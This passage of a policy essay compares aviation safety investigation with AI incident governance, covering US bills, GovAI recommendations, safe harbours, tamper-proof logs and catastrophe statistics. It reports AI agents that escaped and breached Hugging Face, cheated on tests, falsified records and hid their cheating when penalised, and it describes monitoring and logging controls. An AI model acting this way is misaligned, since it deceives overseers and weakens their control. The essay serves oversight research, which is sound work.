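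Counts of entries are as hard to interpret as counts of ASRS reports. If journalists took more interest in escaped agents after the Hugging Face breach, the database could show a steep rise in such incidents even if agents escaped no more often than before.

### Three proposals for an investigator

Arnold and Llerena, who work with the Institute for Law and AI, argue that authorities should have investigative powers as well as the right to receive reports, because they often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident. Two bills in Congress would instead create a separate board. One is from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The other is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major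 Cyber Incidents*).

| | Institute for Law and AI | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who investigates | Public authorities, with help from outside auditors | An independent board that does not regulate | A board within CISA that does not regulate |
| Members | No board | Five | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Trigger | Serious events, within a wider duty to report surprising behaviour, dangerous capabilities and safety failures | Major cyber incidents, plus near misses and systemic weaknesses | Significant cyber incidents, if a majority of the board votes to investigate |
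| Subpoenas | "Investigative powers", not spelled out | Yes | Infosecurity Magazine mentions rules on access to information, but no subpoena power |
| Status in early December 2026 | Published proposal | Bill, not law | Bill, not law |

Markey's board looks most like the NTSB. It could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, so one body would do work that aviation divides between the NTSB and NASA. People might hesitate to report near misses to an organisation that can issue subpoenas, unless the law kept reporting separate from investigation.

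Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, which has sponsors from both parties, reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. But the Act's board would sit inside CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, as the short-lived Cyber Safety Review Board did. Creating the new board by law would make it harder to abolish than the earlier one. Its members might still have to judge advice from CISA, which was one of the three agencies that wrote the October practices on AI incidents.

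Both bills concern cyber incidents, which are only one kind of AI failure. The Hugging Face breach would fit the ROOT CAUSE Act's definition, and could fit Markey's if his board considered Hugging Face's systems important enough. The wiki takeover would be a harder case because nobody stole anything. If a model deceived its developer in training without breaking into anything, the boards might have no reason to investigate. The Institute for Law and AI's broader trigger would cover that.

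Any of these investigators would need a large computing budget. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI in six days. According to Delo, the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, so one inquiry of that size would use almost 3% of it. An investigator that relied on free computing from the developer would need the developer's goodwill.

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form before this Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which should help Markey. They also quote his prediction that Congress would need "new forests" for all the subpoenas it would print when investigating technology companies. Such congressional investigations are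 much more political than the kind his bill proposes.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, and the year's incidents show what each of its recommendations is for.

| Recommendation | What happened without it |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | The wiki takeover had no obvious deadline, because nobody had shown measurable harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Europe's duty begins only when a model reaches the market |
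| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI said that the agents were its own |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Transcripts had gaps and lacked the times of individual actions |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before confirming it |
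| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the independent investigation |

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects an organisation from specified penalties if it reports promptly and fully. GovAI proposes only to pilot it, which seems sensible, since nobody knows how many more incidents AI companies would report if protected. A safe harbour also fits well with the first two recommendations. If the law requires developers to report near misses in private tests, but nobody outside can see the tests, a company risks little by staying silent. A safe harbour and penalties for concealment would both give it a reason to report.

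The duty to report near misses could produce more reports than anyone can read. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and many of them tried to cheat. If each attempt needed its own report, a regulator could end up like the English health service, which collects far more reports than it learns from. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, and letting regulators revise the list of reportable events. Once developers understood a kind of cheating, a regulator could stop asking for individual reports of it and concentrate on new behaviour.

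## Which features could carry over to advanced AI

Most people who want AI companies to copy aviation would start with near misses. Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, complains that catalogues of AI incidents rely on press reports, which come too late to prevent anything. He wants the people who design, build and deploy AI systems to report harm they narrowly avoided, and offers aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as a guide. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis for two more lessons from aviation, separating reporting from liability and having independent bodies investigate.

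In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, an October article for The Conversation, Higgins (2025) likened AI companies to early aircraft makers, saying that each works on safety alone and mostly waits for something to go wrong. Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota, proposed an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which companies, regulators and academics would look for hazards together. He also suggested that every AI product have a button that sends reports to both the company and the new body.

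These proposals work best if the people close to a failure can see it and the equipment records it accurately. Both are usually true of airliners. An AI failure may be visible only to a few engineers, to the developer's management, or to an outsider whose computers an agent has attacked. An agent may also leave false records, as some did in the Hugging Face breach.

| Who reports | What they can see | Why they might not report | What would help |
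| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer | Private tests, training runs and warnings that managers ignored | Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit over confidentiality | Protection from the employer as well as the government |
| The developer | Full logs, the model and planned fixes | Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity | Relief from some penalties, and a heavy penalty for concealment |
| An outside victim | What the agent did to their systems | They may not know that an AI was involved, or whose it was | A way to trace agents, and access to the findings |

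### Independent investigation

The feature of aviation that would carry over best to AI is probably an investigator who works for neither the developer nor its regulator. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites research showing that the causes people identify for an accident can depend on their rank, their job satisfaction and how closely they were involved. A developer that blames one badly worded instruction rather than its training methods may therefore be sincere but still biased by its involvement.

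Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators could also run the event again. If the developer has kept the model and a copy of its computing environment, investigators can restart the agent just before it went wrong, change one instruction and see whether it misbehaves again. They would need many runs, because the same model can act differently each time. They would also need access to the model involved, and METR and Redwood could not use the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Even with access, a replay could mislead them if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

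Victims outside the AI developer should have a larger role in investigations than victims do in aviation. The NTSB excludes claimants' lawyers from its investigations, and passengers' families rarely hold technical evidence. But a company hacked by an AI agent has its own server logs, which the developer doesn't control and the agent may not have been able to alter. That company could join the investigation as a party, as an airline does, while an independent investigator leads it. Engineers should be able to speak to investigators without a manager or company lawyer present.

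A national board could not investigate every AI failure. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that organisations such as airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of their own investigations a year, often completing each in days or weeks. AI developers could investigate routine failures themselves, provided an outside investigator can see the list of cases and take over any of them.

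### Records that an agent can't rewrite

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what investigators would need to explain an agent's failure. They drew on methods such as one from aviation that traces an accident from the immediate mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Their version has three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
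- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send a user's private data to a stranger, and the agent does so. The agent treated text on a page as an order, the page was malicious, and the developer had not filtered what the agent read. Each explanation suggests a different fix, and only the first is likely to require retraining.

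Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of the agent's activity, information about its tools, and access to the system and its documentation to test such explanations. Developers should keep more information than they include in their reports and hand it over on request. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisation's own records, such as who approved a change after release and which risks the organisation had accepted. Without these records, investigators may examine only the agent's behaviour, much as a poor crash inquiry examines only the pilot's.

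A pilot can't rewrite the flight data recorder, but an agent with wide access to a computer may be able to edit its own log. So developers should copy the record of each action to a separate machine where the agent can't change or delete it. They could also sign each use of a tool cryptographically. Ansari found that this held up fairly well even if the company running the agent was uncooperative. A signature can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the agent's stated reason for an action was its real one.

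Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is valuable evidence, but developers can easily make it unreliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. Such penalties can lead a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Hospitals that punished staff for admitting errors had a similar problem, although training a model works quite differently from punishing a person. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence should avoid penalising it in training, and investigators should check it against what the agent did, just as an airline checks a captain's report against the flight data.

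The duty to preserve evidence should begin when anyone notices the failure, whether an engineer, the company or a victim. Evidence can be lost during even a short delay, as the Alaska Airlines voice recording was. Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and intrude on users' privacy, so developers need a fixed retention period for ordinary logs and a rule for extending it after an incident.

### Protected reporting and safe harbours

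The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed two databases, one where AI professionals could raise concerns in confidence and another for users and others affected by AI. Separating them makes sense because engineers need protection, while victims mostly need an answer. Human reports are also still necessary, even though much of the monitoring in AI is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

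Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI engineers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft model, whereas a dozen people may have worked on a particular training run, so removing a name doesn't hide who filed the report. The body that receives reports could combine several before telling the company, but an urgent hazard may not allow the delay. Engineers therefore also need legal protection from retaliation if their employer identifies them.

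For developers, the closest precedent is a separate FAA programme for companies, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out, and carries out a repair the FAA accepts. The violation must have been inadvertent. An AI safe harbour could work similarly:

- The developer reports within a few days of noticing the failure and can correct its account later without penalty.
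- The regulator waives the fine for the failure, but not for deliberate violations, gross negligence or concealment.
- The regulator can't use the report as evidence against the developer, but can use evidence it obtains elsewhere.
- The developer preserves its records, lets outsiders examine them and completes an agreed repair.
- Victims can still claim compensation, and the developer loses its protection if it retaliates against staff.

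ASRS's five-year bar on repeat offenders would work poorly for AI, because a developer running millions of agents would soon be disqualified. A better test would be whether the developer had fixed its earlier failures. Like the ASRS waiver, an AI safe harbour should probably exclude deaths and serious injuries, since those cases need a compulsory investigation anyway.

A safe harbour may not be enough to get developers to report failures. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), which proposed aviation-style investigations for computer security, cites research showing that companies had too little incentive to comply even when reporting was compulsory. Suppose a failure would bring a $10 million fine and $2 million in lawsuits and bad publicity if it became known, and the developer sees a 5% chance that outsiders will discover it. The expected cost of silence is 5% of $12 million, or $600,000.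 Reporting costs $12 million, or $2 million if a safe harbour waives the fine, so silence is cheaper either way.

An additional penalty for concealment could make reporting cheaper than silence. The penalty would have to exceed $228 million without the safe harbour, but only $28 million with it. If victims could trace agents to their owners and the chance of discovery rose to 50%, silence would cost an average of $6 million, and the safe harbour would make reporting cheaper without any extra penalty. Making agents traceable may therefore encourage honest reporting more than a generous waiver would.

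### Pooled data

Airlines can pool their data easily because flights are alike. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, observed that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for anything. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI incident databases have no investigators like aviation's, so they often collect accounts that don't reliably identify causes.

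A flight is also a natural unit for counting, and AI has no agreed equivalent. One entry in the AI Incident Database is about a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. If it gave 1,000 people the same advice, that could count as one incident or 1,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether to count repeated failures separately and whether to count near misses.

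Cybersecurity may offer a better model than aviation for linking reports of the same failure. Its Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier that people in every industry can use. A similar identifier for each AI failure would let analysts connect an engineer's warning, a developer's log and a victim's complaint. An article in CircleID suggested that bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, could help define categories of failure and distribute anonymised lessons without seeing confidential reports.

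Higgins's report button would probably collect millions of complaints about wrong answers, which could help spot trends. Engineers' reports would need a separate queue so that they are not lost among these complaints, as serious reports can be in the English health service's database. Unlike any single log, pooled data could also show whether the same model misbehaves less at companies that tell it about their monitoring than at companies that monitor it secretly. If it does, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

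### Checking the fixes

A developer can repair an AI system much faster than an airline can refit its aircraft. Airlines took about six years to install the collision-avoidance system TCAS after Congress required it, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace every copy almost at once. This doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them.

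Checking whether a repair has worked is harder for an AI model than for an aircraft. An engineer can measure a new rudder valve, but a retrained model may have stopped misbehaving only in situations that resemble the tests. Outside investigators should therefore test the model on cases the developer hasn't seen and keep some of those cases secret for later tests. Repairs outside the model may last longer, since Ansari finds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive.

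A public body could grade developers' responses as the NTSB grades the FAA's, but it would need the power to test repairs for itself. An engineer who reported the problem should get a written answer, which the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 never got. Victims can help by confirming whether the attacks on their systems have stopped.

### When a failure allows no second attempt

The most serious objection to using aviation as a model is that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Higgins counts more than 89,000 aircraft accidents and about 185,000 deaths since 1903, but each accident left people alive to investigate it. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* makes the same point about commercial aviation, which took decades of gradual improvement to reach its safety record.

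Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, made a version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that people must solve the problem on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill them if they get it wrong. He did not claim that the problem would be beyond human science if people had a century and could keep retrying.

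*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) restates the argument with examples from engineering. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a correction. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight. Engineers knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced that flight.

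Yudkowsky thinks the gap between tests and reality will be much larger for AI. He argues that researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must rely on what they learned from those systems when they run a stronger one. The stronger system may also know that its situation has changed. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

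Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay collected several earlier replies. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, thought AI systems might try to deceive people before becoming good at it. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that people can still learn from failures short of extinction and might catch an AI attempting to seize power.

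Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker systems, and had said so in 2022. As one commenter observed, the disagreement is about how much of that knowledge will apply to stronger systems, and the essay doesn't settle it. The jammed rudder pedals in Chicago in 1992 were an unusually informative near miss, because they pointed to the same kind of valve that later failed near Pittsburgh. Even so, the warning did not lead to a complete repair in time. If each new AI system fails in a new way, near misses from earlier systems will be even less informative.

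Learning at aviation's pace could also be too slow. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at r a year and halves every nine years, as the risk to airline passengers did. Added up over all future years, the risk comes to:

r × 9 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 13r

If the starting risk r is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is about 12%. If r is 5%, the chance is almost 50%. These starting values are invented, but they show that a rate of improvement that worked very well for aviation could still be dangerous if the first failure leaves no chance to learn from it.

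Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) raises the further doubt that institutions would act on warnings they received. It describes three reasons why a society may fail to fix a problem that some of its members understand:

- The people who could fix it would gain little or lose by doing so.
- The people who decide can't get reliable information from those who know.
- The system is broken in several places, so nobody can fix it by acting alone.

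His best-known example is an intravenous formula that damaged the livers of sick infants in American hospitals, although a safer alternative existed in Europe. All three reasons could apply to AI. A company that delays a release loses revenue, its regulator can't see private tests, and its rivals may go ahead anyway. These problems aren't inevitable, since aviation partly overcame them over decades with public investigations and rules that bound every airline at once.

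*Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a united and watchful international coalition might learn from a near escape. It argues that today's developers probably wouldn't learn as much, and compares them to alchemists watching their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from the same site, contrasts these developers with NASA and air traffic control, which it says study every failure in detail because catastrophes often result from many minor malfunctions.

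The ignored warnings at Reagan National make air traffic control an awkward example. But if catastrophes do require several malfunctions at once, near misses are worth reporting, because repairing any one of the malfunctions might prevent the catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach shows that people can learn from a near miss, since it caused no deaths and prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Somebody has to recognise the danger first, though. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with bare hands because they didn't know the rays were harmful, and many later had to have their hands amputated.

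### What a clean record can prove

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of disaster and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

In 2025, airlines made 38.7 million flights without a loss-of-control accident. That is about 106,000 flights a day, fewer than the "millions" Higgins mentions. The table compares this record with invented numbers of AI releases that caused no catastrophe.

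| Clean record | 3 ÷ n | Exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38.7 million flights | 1 in 12.9 million | 1 in 12.9 million |
| 100 major AI releases | 3% | 3% |
| 20 major AI releases | 15% | 14% |
| 5 major AI releases | 60% | 45% |

The last row means that five clean releases can't rule out a 45% chance of catastrophe per release, not that the chance is actually that high. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean releases. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who checks the record will find no such catastrophe, however high the risk was.

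A developer might reply that people have run each model millions of times. But those runs share the same training and often the same instructions, so they are not independent trials. Survey statisticians have a formula for estimating how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is just 0.01, a million runs provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound is back to roughly 3%. More runs of the same model would barely help, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

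Even that is generous, because it assumes the runs include the dangerous situation. If an agent misbehaves only when it can disable its own monitoring, it will look safe in a million runs where it can't. The runs also may not be independent, because agents can influence one another, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. Flights aren't perfectly independent either, since the same software caused both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but they involve many aircraft types, crews and airports.

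Developers therefore can't show that a new model is safe just by counting uneventful runs, and they may learn more from investigating one near miss well than from another million such runs. They have to create the dangerous conditions deliberately, in a setting where failure does no harm, and find out why the model behaves as it does.

### Speed, competition and secrecy

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post, argues that major advances now arrive from month to month and that casual observers can't distinguish them from steady progress. The Alaska Airlines inquiry took almost 18 months, and if an AI inquiry took that long, the model it investigated might no longer be in use by the end. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incident categories can also go out of date, since a classification based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents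 under "other".

Investigators can warn people before they finish an investigation. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations 37 days after the Washington collision, and METR and Redwood published their findings within a month of OpenAI agreeing to their inquiry. Findings about a retired model can also be useful if its successor was trained similarly. The fast pace of AI development is therefore a reason to publish findings in stages, with the facts first and the deeper causes later.

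Competition is a greater obstacle. Higgins says the organisations in CAST decided early not to compete over safety, and airlines had a commercial reason to agree, because one airline's crash also frightens other airlines' passengers. AI developers compete to release the most capable model, and a developer that delays a release for safety may lose customers to a rival. Uniform rules would reduce that disadvantage within a country, though not between countries. Shared liability, which worked for American nuclear operators, could give developers a stronger interest in one another's safety.

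Developers also have more reason than airlines to keep incident details secret. Their training methods are valuable secrets, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same. Such reports could also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from them how to evade investigators. ASIAS shows that competitors will share sensitive data through a trusted intermediary, and cybersecurity researchers commonly delay publishing a flaw until the supplier has fixed it. Investigators could use an intermediary and delay publication too, as long as the developer doesn't decide how long the delay lasts.

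### Unsettled causes and Perrow's theory

Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to explain why a model behaved as it did. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Investigators may also disagree about how to classify an incident. Sidhu and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database offers several ways of classifying incidents because reasonable people may classify the same one differently.

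Aviation has also had to act on incomplete explanations, as it did with the Boeing 737 rudder valve. A developer that can't explain why an agent attacked another company can still cut off the agent's internet access. That fix might address only the symptom, so reports should state how confident the investigators are and what would change their minds.

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after Three Mile Island. He argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because they can also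 interact with the other parts.

The Hugging Face breach fits this description well. Impossible tasks, a hidden way to communicate and an automated scorer might each have been a minor defect alone, but together they produced an attack that OpenAI hadn't foreseen. The agents also worked too fast for people to follow. Aviation's method of removing one cause at a time would work poorly if new combinations of causes kept appearing.

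Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants were more hopeful. They found that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents by training constantly, keeping backup systems and letting junior staff stop the work. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of alarming near misses, which he thought supported Perrow, and organisations that were often reluctant to learn from them.

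Perrow also thought that designers could make some systems simpler and looser, and that air traffic control had done so. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that one crew's mistake usually doesn't endanger another. Developers could similarly prevent agents from contacting one another, give each one only the tools it needs, and require a person's approval before any irreversible action. These measures would make agents slower and less useful, so a developer facing competition may not adopt them voluntarily. Perrow advised abandoning any system that could cause a catastrophe and couldn't be loosened enough, as he believed was true of nuclear power.
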